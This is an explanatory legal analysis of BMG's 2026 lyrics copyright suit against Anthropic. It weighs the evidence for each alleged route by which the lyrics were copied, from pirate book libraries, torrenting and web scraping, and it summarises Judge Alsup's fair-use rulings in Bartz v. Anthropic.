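# BMG's claim that Anthropic took song lyrics from pirated online libraries

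## Lyrics, pirate libraries and the law of copying

*BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Anthropic PBC* is a copyright lawsuit over song lyrics that the music publisher BMG filed on 17 March 2026 in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. BMG, founded in 2008, describes itself as the fourth-largest music company in the world and has rights in nearly four million songs. Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text. BMG's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Anthropic copied its lyrics without permission, partly from websites and partly from online collections of pirated books, and that Claude has repeated some of them to users. The allegation about pirated books rests largely on an earlier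 case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a group of authors sued over the same collections.

### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song usually involves two copyrights, one for the musical composition, which includes any words, and one for the sound recording, which is a particular performance captured on tape or in a file. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of "Rolling in the Deep," which Adele and Paul Epworth wrote. A recording of Aretha Franklin singing it is a separate work. The office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* says that different people commonly own the two works and license them separately.

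Lyrics are part of the composition, so a typed page of lyrics copies a composition, or part of one, even though it contains no music. BMG's case therefore does not depend on Anthropic having used any audio.

Music publishing deals explain why the plaintiff is a company and not the songwriters. In a traditional deal, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*, the songwriter assigns the copyright to a music publisher. The publisher licenses the song, collects the royalties, keeps a share and passes on the rest. It may also take action against people who use the song without a licence. The publisher's licences cover sheet music, films and video games as well as records, and a website needs permission to display lyrics.

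Copyright gives its owner several exclusive rights, and two of them matter most here. The reproduction right covers making copies. The distribution right covers passing copies to the public, and the University of Iowa's reprint of the statute, *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, lists sale "or other transfer of ownership", rental, lease and lending. Distribution doesn't require payment, and the Copyright Office's own examples include giving downloads away. Someone who photocopies a songbook and puts the copy in a drawer has reproduced every song in it. Handing out photocopies at a concert would be distribution as well. Either act infringes unless the owner has agreed or the law excuses it.

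### Why a library of pirated books contains lyrics

A pirate library, also called a shadow library, is an online collection of books copied and shared without the copyright owners' permission. Three such collections recur in the litigation against Anthropic: LibGen (Library Genesis), PiLiMi (Pirate Library Mirror, where "mirror" means a duplicate of another collection) and Books3.

Books3 has the best-documented history, because it became part of a well-known public dataset for training language models. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined 22 collections of English text, from patents to chat logs. They included Books3 because long books help a model handle long stretches of text and tell coherent stories. They traced it to a copy of Bibliotik, a members-only file-sharing site, that Shawn Presser released in 2020. Books3 held about 101 GiB of text (a GiB is slightly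 more than a gigabyte) in documents that averaged 538 KiB. That works out to about 196,600 books, close to the 196,640 copies that BMG, citing *Bartz*, says Anthropic downloaded from Books3. BMG cites the same ruling for much larger numbers from the other two collections, at least five million copies from LibGen and two million from PiLiMi.

None of these is a music collection, but many books contain songs. The most obvious are songbooks, which print licensed lyrics or sheet music for people to play and sing from. BMG believes that Books3 includes a Rolling Stones sheet music anthology and the songbook for Justin Bieber's album *Believe*. Biographies and works of criticism also quote lyrics, and some novelists open chapters with a line or two. Those quotations are usually short and may have been licensed or otherwise lawful, so they are a weaker basis for a lawsuit than a songbook that prints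 the words in full.

A single pirated songbook file may contain dozens of compositions, each with its own copyright and possibly its own publisher, whereas a pirated novel is ordinarily one work. A company could therefore download one songbook and copy works belonging to several owners, none of whom published the book.

### Scraping and torrenting

Lyrics also reach training data by a more ordinary route, scraping, which means copying text from websites with automated tools. A program called a crawler visits a page, saves its contents, follows its links and repeats the process. A company can run its own crawler or use someone else's results. Common Crawl, a public collection of website crawls that goes back to 2008, is the standard source of such results, and Gao and colleagues extracted 227 GiB of text from it for their dataset. They also included captions that people had written for YouTube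 videos, which for music videos are largely lyrics.

A scraped web page and a pirated songbook may contain exactly the same lyrics, but the songbook was an unlawful copy before a company copied it. A lyrics website may well have paid a publisher for the right to display the words. That licence does not automatically extend to a company that copies the page, but the page itself was lawful. Judges have disagreed about how much the unlawful source should matter.

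The method of downloading matters as well. An ordinary download runs in one direction: a server holds the file, the user's computer requests it, and the server sends it. BitTorrent works differently. Its inventor, Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, explained that people who are downloading the same file at the same time upload pieces of it to each other, which moves the cost of distribution from the host to the downloaders. Using BitTorrent is called torrenting. The appeals court for the western United States, the Ninth Circuit, had to describe the process in a case about film piracy, and the account by Berzon (2013), in *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung*, is a good one for people who are not engineers. In outline:

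1. Someone who has the whole file creates a second, very small file called a torrent. It contains none of the book or film. It lists the size of the original, the number of pieces, a digital fingerprint for checking the download, and the address of a tracker, which is a server that helps users find each other.
2. Another user finds the torrent on a website and opens it in a BitTorrent program. The program contacts the tracker and receives the addresses of people who are sharing the file.
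3. The program connects to those people directly and collects different pieces from several of them at once. A piece is typically a quarter of a megabyte.
4. As soon as the user has a piece, the program can send it to others who lack it. Uploading thus begins well before the download is complete.
5. Once all the pieces have arrived, the program reassembles the file.

The people swapping pieces form a "swarm", and the system gives each of them a reason to contribute. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) describes a version in which a program reserves most of its uploading for the users who are sending it data fastest. Those who send nothing can expect slower downloads.

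Users who don't upload can still download. Cohen noted that a program can refuse to upload to a given user, that the rules for such refusals are not strictly part of the protocol, and that people often stop uploading as soon as their own download ends. Cohen thought a good set of rules should be only "somewhat resistant" to users who download without uploading. BMG's statement that BitTorrent users "instantaneously begin to distribute" what they receive fairly describes how the software normally behaves, but it is not evidence of what Anthropic's computers uploaded. Establishing that depends on the software's settings and any surviving logs.

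When a torrent contains many books, the protocol treats the files as one long string and cuts it into pieces, so a user may upload parts of some books and nothing from others. At a quarter of a megabyte per piece, a text of average Books3 length would fill about two pieces. One piece could therefore contain the complete words of many songs, but only if it came from a book that included them.

### One download, two claims

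Receiving the file makes a copy, which engages the reproduction right, and sending pieces of it to strangers engages the distribution right. Loeb & Loeb's summary *Columbia Pictures Industries Inc et al v Fung et al* (2010) reports that the trial judge in the film case treated uploading and downloading as independent grounds of liability. In a 2001 case against the music-sharing service Napster, the Ninth Circuit had held that users who downloaded songs infringed the reproduction right and users who uploaded them infringed the distribution right, according to the Internet Law Treatise's *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster Inc*.

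This gives a copyright owner two chances to win. Even if a company persuades a court that it had a good reason to make a copy for its own use, it would still have to justify sending copies to other people, and its reason for the download may not justify the upload. The owner, however, has to prove that the upload happened.

### Fair use

The most important defence in these cases is fair use, which in US law allows some copying without permission. Congress named criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as typical examples, but left judges to decide each case by weighing four factors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* explains them.

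To decide whether copying is fair use, judges consider its purpose and character. Noncommercial and educational copying is more likely to qualify than commercial copying. So is "transformative" copying, which adds something new, has a further purpose and does not substitute for the original. Judges also consider the nature of the work. Fair use is harder to establish for a creative work than for a factual one, and the U.S. Copyright Office lists a song as an example of a creative work. They weigh both the length and the importance of the part copied. A short extract can be too much if it is the heart of the work, though courts have occasionally allowed copying of an entire work. Finally, they consider the effect on the market, including lost sales, harm to markets the owner might enter later, and what would happen if such copying became widespread.

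Copyright law sets no number of words or lines that is always safe to copy. Four lines are a tiny part of a novel, but they may be the chorus of a song.

Napster argued that its users were sampling songs before buying them, or getting access to music they already owned on disc, which is known as space-shifting. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments, holding that sampling was a commercial use that harmed the market for CDs and digital downloads, and that space-shifting did not excuse the copying when the same system also made the files available to other people. The case was clear because users were taking entire creative works for the purpose for which people ordinarily buy them, and a free copy could easily replace a sale. Training a language model is a less familiar purpose, and a company that downloads a book, stores it and trains on it has arguably made several uses of it. A court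 may have to weigh the fair-use factors separately for each use.

### Complaints, rulings and settlements

The legal documents in this dispute differ a great deal in what they prove.

A complaint opens a lawsuit, and its claims are allegations until a court rules on them. The plaintiff's lawyers write it before the defendant has answered and, usually, before either side has had to hand over evidence. BMG's lawyers repeatedly write "upon information and belief", which means that BMG believes a claim but cannot yet vouch for it first-hand. They also say that discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, will show the full extent of the alleged copying.

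A summary judgment ruling carries more weight. A judge may decide an issue without a trial if the two sides have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter to it. In the film case, the trial judge granted summary judgment because undisputed facts made the defendant liable, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. If the judge denies summary judgment, the issue remains open for trial, and the party that asked for it could still win.

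At class certification, a judge decides whether a group's claims have enough in common for one or more plaintiffs to represent the group in a single case. The judge may describe a good deal of evidence but does not decide who should win. BMG is suing for itself, so its case involves no class, but it takes its download figures for LibGen, PiLiMi and Books3 from the class certification ruling in *Bartz*. It cites the separate summary judgment ruling for Anthropic's plan to keep the books "forever".

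A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiffs give up their claims, usually in return for payment and without the defendant admitting anything. In a class action, a judge must approve the terms as fair to the class members, but that approval is not a finding of infringement. A settlement, however large, also sets no precedent for copyright owners it does not cover. Published Ninth Circuit opinions, such as those in the Napster and film cases, bind district judges in California. The *Bartz* rulings came from a district judge, so other district judges are free to disagree with them.

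## What BMG alleges about where the lyrics came from

BMG's complaint, No. 5:26-cv-02334, describes several ways its lyrics could have reached Anthropic. For each, BMG must prove that Anthropic used the source and that the source contained BMG's songs. For the pirated books, BMG can support the first point with a judge's rulings, but its evidence for the second is much weaker.

Anthropic publishes only general descriptions of its training data. BMG quotes the documents that Anthropic released with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They list public internet material from May 2025 or earlier, private data from outside parties, work by labelling services and contractors, conversations of users who agreed to share them, and data that Anthropic generated itself. They don't identify any website or book. BMG accuses Anthropic of withholding the details to conceal its copying,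 and asks the court to order a full account of which BMG lyrics Anthropic trained on and how it collected them. Meanwhile, BMG's lawyers have assembled their own account from court rulings, research papers and journalism.

### Lyric websites and Common Crawl

BMG alleges that Anthropic scraped Musixmatch and LyricFind, two sites licensed to display BMG's lyrics. BMG makes the allegation on information and belief, cites no source for it and names no song. Fortune (2026) reported that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music later accused Anthropic of scraping the same two sites, but their accusation doesn't corroborate BMG's.

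BMG's complaint contains some indirect support in its discussion of a different claim, the removal of copyright management information (CMI), meaning the titles, names and notices that identify a work and its owner. BMG alleges that Anthropic tested at least three programs for extracting the main text from a document, namely Readability, Newspaper and jusText. Citing a filing in *Concord I*, the suit that Universal, Concord and ABKCO brought against Anthropic in 2023, BMG says jusText left too much "useless junk" in a scraped web page. A company that compares such programs is presumably processing many web pages, but the comparison does not show which pages they were or whether any came from a lyrics site.

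BMG has a better source for its claim that Anthropic used Common Crawl, the public collection of website crawls. It says Anthropic has admitted this, and cites *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper that Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2021. The paper is hard to dispute because it is Anthropic's account of its own work, but it describes early work, from before Anthropic released any version of Claude. BMG alleges on information and belief that Anthropic also used Common Crawl for later models.

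BMG is less specific about what Common Crawl contained. It believes the collection included its lyrics from the two licensed sites, and cites an April 2023 *Washington Post* article about the websites behind AI training data, but again names no song. This gap looks easy to fill. Common Crawl's archives are public, so an expert can check whether and when a crawler saved a lyrics page. It would be harder to show that the page passed Anthropic's own filtering and went into a training set.

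### The Pile, its video captions and its books

BMG alleges that Anthropic trained on the Pile, a public dataset of 22 text collections through which Books3 became well known. BMG relies on a July 2024 investigation by Annie Gilbertson and colleagues at Proof News, a journalism site. Two of the collections are relevant to BMG's claim.

One dataset consists of captions that people had typed for 173,651 YouTube videos. BMG states, without the usual "upon information and belief", that these captions contain the lyrics of its songs "7 Rings" and "Rain On Me". It cites the dataset's documentation, the Proof News investigation and Proof News's page for searching the videos. This is fairly good evidence for a complaint, because anyone with the dataset can check it. But BMG doesn't identify the videos, which could be official videos, cover versions or people talking over excerpts, so it hasn't yet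 shown how much of each lyric the captions contain.

The other collection is Books3. BMG believes it contains "You Can't Always Get What You Want" in *Rolling Stones - Sheet Music Anthology* and "Beauty And A Beat" in the songbook *Justin Bieber - Believe*. BMG's sources are an August 2023 article in *The Atlantic* by Alex Reisner, who investigated the contents of Books3, and a later *Atlantic* page about the collection.

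BMG also argues that the contents of The Pile and Common Crawl were public knowledge, so Anthropic knew or should have known that it was copying BMG's works. That is plausible for Books3 as a whole, because Gao and colleagues described its origins in their paper. It is doubtful for any particular song, because someone can know that a collection contains pirated books without knowing that one of them is a Justin Bieber songbook.

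### LibGen and PiLiMi

The torrenting allegation is the best supported of the complaint's allegations about Anthropic's conduct. BMG takes both the number of books and a motive from *Bartz*, alleging that Anthropic used torrents to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

BMG then names three songs that it believes Anthropic torrented: "Rain on Me", "Sympathy for the Devil" and "Grenade". It doesn't say which books contained them or which pirate library the books came from, and it cites no source. Nor does it connect "Sympathy for the Devil" to the Rolling Stones anthology it found in Books3, though that anthology might well include the song.

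BMG also seems to have the wrong date for the LibGen download, which it puts in June 2022. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026) cites the same page of the *Bartz* ruling as BMG but gives the date as June 2021. The publishers in *Concord II*, the second suit by Universal, Concord and ABKCO, also give June 2021, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Anthropic for $3bn over ‘brazen’ copyright infringement of 20,000+ songs*. The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect whether a BMG song was in the files. It could affect which early models Anthropic had the opportunity to train on the files, since BMG says that Anthropic was training models by February 2021 and supplying them to business partners in 2022.

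Music Business Worldwide's *BMG sues Anthropic for infringement* wrongly attributes to BMG an allegation that Amodei "personally discussed and authorized" the torrenting from LibGen. Those words come from the *Concord II* complaint. BMG's original complaint quotes the remark about the slog and refers to downloads by an unnamed co-founder, but it does not allege that Amodei authorised them.

### Scanned books and the central library

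Anthropic also bought millions of printed books and scanned them. BMG, drawing on *Bartz* and a January 2026 article in *The Washington Post*, says Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had led Google's book-scanning program, and tasked him with obtaining "all the books in the world". Turvey briefly pursued licences from publishers, then let the conversations lapse. Contractors cut the bindings off the books, trimmed the pages and scanned them into PDF files with searchable text. According to Fortune, the plan was called Project Panama.

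BMG believes that the scanned books included "numerous" songbooks and sheet music collections, but it doesn't name any of them or any songs. Anthropic paid for the paper copies, so this would not be a claim about piracy even if BMG is right. BMG still calls the scans unauthorised.

Finally, BMG alleges that Anthropic kept the pirated books, the scans and material from The Pile in a central library, a permanent, general-purpose store separate from its training sets. The library could contain a BMG song only if one of the other routes had supplied it. It matters legally because BMG treats keeping each copy as a separate infringement, whether or not Anthropic trained on it. The library may also be the most useful source of evidence. BMG believes that Anthropic stored the files in the format it obtained them in, which would make it possible to search them for songbooks.

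### How well BMG supports each allegation

For each route, the table below separates the two things BMG has to prove, because the support for them can be quite different. "Belief" means that BMG makes the allegation on information and belief and cites nothing specific for it.

| Route | Evidence that Anthropic used it | Evidence that it contained BMG's lyrics | Songs BMG names |
|---|---|---|---|
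| Anthropic's own scraping | Belief, with indirect support from a *Concord I* filing | Belief | None |
| Common Crawl | Anthropic's 2021 paper | Belief, with a *Washington Post* article about websites | None |
| YouTube captions in The Pile | Proof News investigation | Published dataset and Proof News search page | "7 Rings", "Rain On Me" |
| Books3 | *Bartz* ruling, and Proof News for the copy in The Pile | *The Atlantic*'s reporting | "You Can't Always Get What You Want", "Beauty And A Beat" |
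| LibGen and PiLiMi | *Bartz* rulings | Belief | "Rain on Me", "Sympathy for the Devil", "Grenade" |
| Scanned print books | *Bartz* ruling and *The Washington Post* | Belief | None |
| Central library | *Bartz* rulings | Depends on the other routes | None |

The *Bartz* rulings appear only in the second column because the plaintiffs were book authors, and the judge had no reason to ask whether the files contained anyone's songs. The rulings give BMG a good account of what Anthropic downloaded, but BMG has to show for itself that the files included songs.

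BMG makes another argument that applies to all the routes. It alleges that Claude has given users all or much of the lyrics to four songs, including "Kryptonite", "Uptown Funk" and "What a Wonderful World", and that Claude could not have done so unless Anthropic had trained it on them. This reasoning is sensible for long, nearly exact passages, because a model that reproduces several verses word for word has almost certainly processed them somewhere. But the words of "What a Wonderful World" are the same on a licensed website as in a pirated songbook, so Claude's output can't show which of the two Anthropic copied and is almost no evidence of piracy.

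### From millions of books to one song

The weakest step in BMG's argument is inferring from the size of the downloads that they included a given song. Anthropic downloaded seven million books from LibGen and PiLiMi, but songbooks are a tiny part of such collections. When Concord, Universal and other publishers asked in August 2025 to add a piracy claim to their first suit, they said that LibGen held over a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Government's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). A thousand would be one in 5,000 of the five million copies that Anthropic took from LibGen. The total number of downloads is therefore very weak evidence that "Grenade" was among them.

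A thousand songbooks could still contain many songs. In their own suit, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell allege that the torrented books contained lyrics and sheet music for "hundreds or more" of their compositions, including "Livin' On a Prayer" and "Hallelujah". The independent publisher Round Hill Music alleges that hundreds of the books from LibGen contained its lyrics and compositions, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic, alleging the books it torrented from LibGen* (2026), an item on a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies. All three publishers have an interest in the outcome, but if their allegations are even roughly right, it would be very surprising if none of BMG's nearly four million songs had been in the same files. BMG can probably show that Anthropic torrented some of its songs, but it has to show which ones, because it is claiming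 damages for each infringed work.

The two songbooks in Books3 are the best test of how such proof might work, because they are the only books BMG names in the body of the complaint as containing its songs.

BMG would start with the printed books. It would have to check a copy of the *Believe* songbook to confirm that "Beauty And A Beat" is in it, which should be straightforward because an album's songbook normally follows the track list. It would also need the contents page of the Rolling Stones anthology, because the title doesn't show which songs the editor chose.

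Next, BMG has to show that Books3 contains a file of each book. *The Atlantic*'s reporting is a good lead, and a technical expert could settle the point by searching a copy of the dataset. Books3 is much easier to investigate than a pirate library whose catalogue changes, because it circulated publicly as a fixed collection.

The evidence connecting Anthropic to Books3 is unusually strong. The number of copies in the *Bartz* ruling closely matches the estimated size of the whole collection, so Anthropic's co-founder appears to have taken all of it. Any songbook in Books3 would then also have been in Anthropic's copy. BMG would not need the Proof News investigation, because the *Bartz* finding concerns Books3 directly, whether or not Anthropic also used The Pile.

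Books3 is a collection of plain text, and sheet music converts badly to text. The notes are lost, and the words, which are usually printed in syllables under the notes, may come out as fragments, in the wrong order, or not at all if the pages were images. A file with the title of a songbook could therefore contain complete lyrics, a jumble, or little more than the table of contents, and someone has to read it to find out. Missing notes would not defeat the claim, since lyrics are part of the composition, but they could matter elsewhere in the case. In *Concord II*, Anthropic has attacked the publishers' CMI claim by arguing that they never alleged it possessed their full compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

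BMG says that it owns or controls each listed song "in whole or in part" and that all of them are registered with the Copyright Office. Like any publisher, it would have to prove this for each song.

None of these steps looks especially difficult. If BMG had the right file, it could probably find out within days whether it can prove that Anthropic copied the lyrics of "Beauty And A Beat" from a pirated book.

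The two songs in BMG's example may not support its claim about torrenting, because BMG does not clearly allege that Anthropic torrented Books3. In its list of Anthropic's downloads, BMG says that a co-founder used BitTorrent for LibGen and that Anthropic obtained PiLiMi "through torrenting". For Books3 it alleges only "downloading and copying", although it includes the download in a list of "illegal torrenting". It also says that the pirated books in Books3 were originally torrented, but this describes how the people who assembled the collection got them. If Anthropic's co-founder obtained Books3 by an ordinary download, that would still be copying from a pirated source, but it would not involve uploading to strangers.

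BMG has named books in the collection that Anthropic may not have torrented, but none in the two that it did, LibGen and PiLiMi. For "Sympathy for the Devil", BMG would need to find a songbook in either catalogue, check that it was there by the time of the download, and show that Anthropic took the file. A catalogue entry alone would not be enough, because the ruling's figures of "at least" five million and two million copies don't establish that Anthropic took everything. Anthropic's own records, which BMG can request in discovery, would be the natural place to look.

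### Why there are two lists of songs

BMG attached two lists of compositions to its complaint. Exhibit A applies to the training claim, which covers copying to train Claude, lyrics in Claude's outputs and storage in the central library. It also applies to three other claims, two that would make Anthropic responsible for infringement by Claude's users and one about copyright management information (CMI). Exhibit B applies only to the torrenting claim. BMG describes both lists as examples and in effect reserves the right to add more songs.

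Separate lists make sense because the claims need different proof. A song that Anthropic scraped from Musixmatch and trained on belongs in Exhibit A, even if no pirated book contained it. A song in a torrented songbook belongs in Exhibit B, even if Anthropic never opened the file. That could have happened by BMG's account, because BMG alleges that Anthropic selected only some of the works in its central library for training. A song can belong on both lists, and BMG says that each kind of copying is a separate infringement.

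The claims partly overlap, because under the torrenting claim BMG also alleges that Anthropic used the torrented works for training, for Claude's outputs and for its central library. A judge who ruled one of those uses lawful would therefore have to work out what remained of each claim.

Music Business Worldwide reports 493 allegedly infringed compositions, Claims Journal (2026) reports 493 examples, and BMG's law firm, Manatt, refers to "nearly 500" compositions. None of the three says how many songs are in each exhibit or in both, so it is unclear whether the figure counts different songs or entries in the exhibits. If it counts different songs, many of them could be in both exhibits. If it counts entries, any song in both was counted twice, and there may be fewer than 493 different songs.

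The body of the complaint suggests that the two lists overlap somewhat, because BMG names "Rain on Me" both as a song in the YouTube captions and as one that Anthropic torrented. The body offers little other evidence of overlap, since it names only nine BMG songs as examples. It links three of the nine to torrents and two to identified books, with no song in both groups. BMG's allegation of piracy by torrenting covers only the works in Exhibit B, not all 493.

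### The letter, the public statements and the amended complaint

BMG's lawyers sent Anthropic a cease-and-desist letter on 24 December 2025, and BMG filed its complaint 83 days later. BMG says that Anthropic did not respond to the letter and never tried to license BMG's songs or discuss doing so.

The letter may help BMG argue that any copying after that date was deliberate. It can't show what anyone at Anthropic knew when they downloaded the books more than three years earlier. BMG doesn't quote the letter in its complaint, so it is unclear whether the lawyers identified particular songs or only objected to the use of BMG's catalogue. A list of titles would be better evidence of what Anthropic knew than a general objection.

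The day after BMG filed its lawsuit, a company spokesperson told Music Business Worldwide that Anthropic was "knowingly engaging in widespread and systematic infringement". The spokesperson objected in particular to training on works from "unauthorized torrent sites", and added that BMG could support generative AI if companies obtained permission and paid. To prove that Anthropic trained on a torrented copy of any one song, BMG would have to show both that a torrented book contained the song and that Anthropic chose that book for training, which is harder than proving the torrenting or the training separately.

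Anthropic's spokespeople did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal, and Music Business Worldwide had seen no public comment from the company by 18 March. Its position has since become public through court filings.

BMG later amended its complaint, and Anthropic asked the court on 13 October 2026 to dismiss parts of the new version. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) summarises the motion, in which the CMI claim, originally the fifth, is now the third. The simplest explanation is that BMG dropped the two claims about infringement by Claude's users and kept the torrenting claim as the second, though the numbering alone doesn't prove it. The claims about users concerned Claude's outputs and used the songs in Exhibit A, so dropping them would not have changed the piracy allegations.

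BMG's amended complaint also includes six examples of Claude's outputs. Anthropic says all six come from a declaration that an investigator made for *Concord I* in 2023. The original complaint had named songs only on information and belief. The examples strengthen the inference that Anthropic trained on the lyrics, but again they don't identify the source.

Torrenting is still part of BMG's case. In the October motion, Anthropic's lawyers describe BMG's allegations that the company removed copyright management information from "torrented works" and used datasets from third parties. PayAuthors doesn't mention any new book titles, a corrected date for LibGen or a revised Exhibit B. Since Anthropic's motion was about other parts of the case, the absence of these changes from PayAuthors is only weak evidence that BMG left its piracy allegations unchanged.

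## The Bartz ruling on training and on pirated copies

BMG takes its account of the downloads from two 2025 opinions in *Bartz v. Anthropic* by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In the *Order on Fair Use* (787 F. Supp. 3d 1007), issued in June, Alsup decided which of Anthropic's copies fair use could excuse. In the *Order on Class Certification* (791 F. Supp. 3d 1038), issued in July, he decided which copyright owners could sue as a group. He concluded that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books and scan books it had bought, but that fair use did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated ones. BMG can therefore use *Bartz* to support its piracy claim, while Anthropic can use it against much of the training claim.

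### The downloads and the scanned books

The plaintiffs were the novelist Andrea Bartz, the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, and two companies that market Bartz's and Johnson's books. They sued in August 2024. Anthropic asked for an early ruling on fair use, which it had to prove because fair use is a defence. Alsup counted gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. For example, the company had given the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into its training sets and then taken it back.

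By Alsup's account, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021 and torrented the LibGen books in June 2021, so BMG has the wrong year for LibGen. Anthropic turned to PiLiMi in July 2022. Its engineers compared the catalogues first and, of the seven million books available there, downloaded only the two million or so that they lacked. Alsup wrote that Anthropic knew all three collections were pirated.

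The total of more than seven million counts copies across the three collections, and many titles appear more than once. Anthropic's expert searched for 82 popular titles and found at least 65 of them in each collection. According to Alsup, the switch to BitTorrent happened because the government was shutting down centralised pirate sites. That suggests Mann got Books3 by an ordinary download, which would not support BMG's torrenting claim.

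Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books, "for legal reasons", but it kept them. Its models did worse without them, and the company wanted replacements at least as good. Its chief executive and its head of training discussed what it would cost to buy every book in LibGen. In 2024 Tom Turvey's team began buying print books, which Anthropic scanned. The team spent many millions of dollars on books from distributors and retailers, many of them second-hand. The purchases included all nine books at issue in the case.

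Employees called the central library a "research library" or "generalized data area" and saw no compelling reason to delete anything from it. Engineers browsed it, chose sets of books for a particular model, and tried different mixtures to see which worked best. They copied each chosen book into a training set, removed page numbers and other clutter, and converted the text into numbers, which they copied many more times during training. The authors also said that each finished model held a compressed copy of the books, which Alsup assumed for the sake of argument.

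Much of the ruling depends on the fact that Anthropic kept the pirated books it decided not to train on.

### Judging each use separately

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single use, training, and that every copy it made served that purpose. The authors argued that there were at least two uses, because Anthropic had first built a library and then trained models on parts of it.

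Alsup sided with the authors. He relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about a Warhol portrait made from a photograph of Prince. The justices considered only whether the foundation's licensing of the portrait to a magazine was fair use, not whether the portrait was fair use in general. Alsup read the case to require that judges identify each use of a work and assess it separately, based on what the copier did with the work rather than what the copier intended.

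Alsup found a close parallel in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1992 case about an oil company's scientific journals. Texaco had paid for the copies in its library. Its scientists infringed when they photocopied articles for their personal files, although photocopying the same articles for use in the laboratory might have been fair. Anthropic's position was weaker than Texaco's because it had not paid for the pirated copies in its library.

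Alsup then applied the four fair-use factors to three groups of copies:

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

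Alsup called the purpose of training transformative, "spectacularly so". A model learns statistical relationships between fragments of text and then produces new text. He compared this to a person who reads widely and then writes. Readers may have to pay to get a book, but they don't pay again to remember it or learn from its style. The authors objected that the models had memorised their books. Alsup found that this made no difference, because Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy.

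That absence also settled whether Anthropic had copied too much. Anthropic had copied entire books, but Alsup focused on how much of them reached the public. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none, but still found the copying reasonable because a model needs billions of words and one book was about as suitable as another.

The authors argued that training would hurt the market for their books by producing a flood of competing ones. Alsup assumed it would, but compared their complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. The authors also said they were losing fees for licensing books as training data. Alsup assumed that a market for such licenses could develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it.

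**Scanning.** Alsup approved the scans because Anthropic had bought each paper book, destroyed it, and replaced it with one file that took up less space and was searchable. The number of copies stayed the same, and he saw no evidence that Anthropic had shared the files outside the company. This reasoning was narrower than Anthropic's argument that the scans were a step towards training. The authors might have liked to charge more for a digital edition, but Alsup held that they had no right to insist on it.

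Anthropic had no lawful copies for its pirated library to replace. It had collected millions of complete books in case some proved useful. Libraries ordinarily serve that purpose, and they pay for their books, so each pirated file displaced a purchase "copy for copy". Anthropic's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a researcher can't simply take any textbook, because that would destroy academic publishing. Anthropic argued that the loss from one book was too small to count. Alsup replied that a judge has to consider what would happen if the law allowed everyone to do the same.

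Alsup denied Anthropic summary judgment on the pirated copies and ordered a trial about them and about damages. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, and the denial was not a final judgment that it had infringed. In July he wrote that the June opinion made Anthropic "liable for all pirated copies", which goes further than that opinion did. The case settled before the trial.

### Objections to the split

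A natural objection to Alsup's approach is that nobody can train on a book without first getting a copy, so a judge who approves of the training should also approve of getting the copy. Anthropic cited *Sega v. Accolade*, in which the Ninth Circuit excused Accolade for copying Sega's game cartridges to learn how to make compatible games. Anthropic argued that the appeals court had looked only at the final purpose. Alsup replied that Accolade had bought the cartridges and copied them solely to learn from them, and that nothing in the decision allowed a company to pirate its first copy.

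That is a good answer for books that Anthropic stored but never trained on. It is weaker for books that Anthropic did train on, because the reason for treating the library as a separate use is then mostly that Anthropic kept the files afterwards. A company that downloaded a pirated book, trained on it and deleted it at once could say that it never built a library.

Alsup anticipated this. He doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the company discards the copy immediately. But he also wrote that he did not need to decide the case on that rule. The remark is therefore an aside, and another judge could reject it while accepting the rest of the opinion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a second judge in the same district took a view of pirated downloads much closer to Anthropic's.

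Anthropic also relied on cases that search-engine companies had won after copying images, some of them from pirate sites. Alsup distinguished those cases from Anthropic's. One search engine had turned the images straight into thumbnails and deleted the full-sized versions, and another had come across pirated images only because it was indexing the whole web. Anthropic went to pirate libraries to get the books, and it kept the copies.

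Anthropic also pointed out that the authors would have earned nothing if it had borrowed books from a library, as Google did for its book-search project, or bought them second-hand. Alsup answered that Anthropic "did not do those things", which is true but doesn't explain what the authors lost. His discussion of the market is a better answer. Someone once paid for a second-hand book, and it is a single copy, whereas anyone can make another free copy of a pirated file. If the law allowed such copying, few companies would have any reason to buy books.

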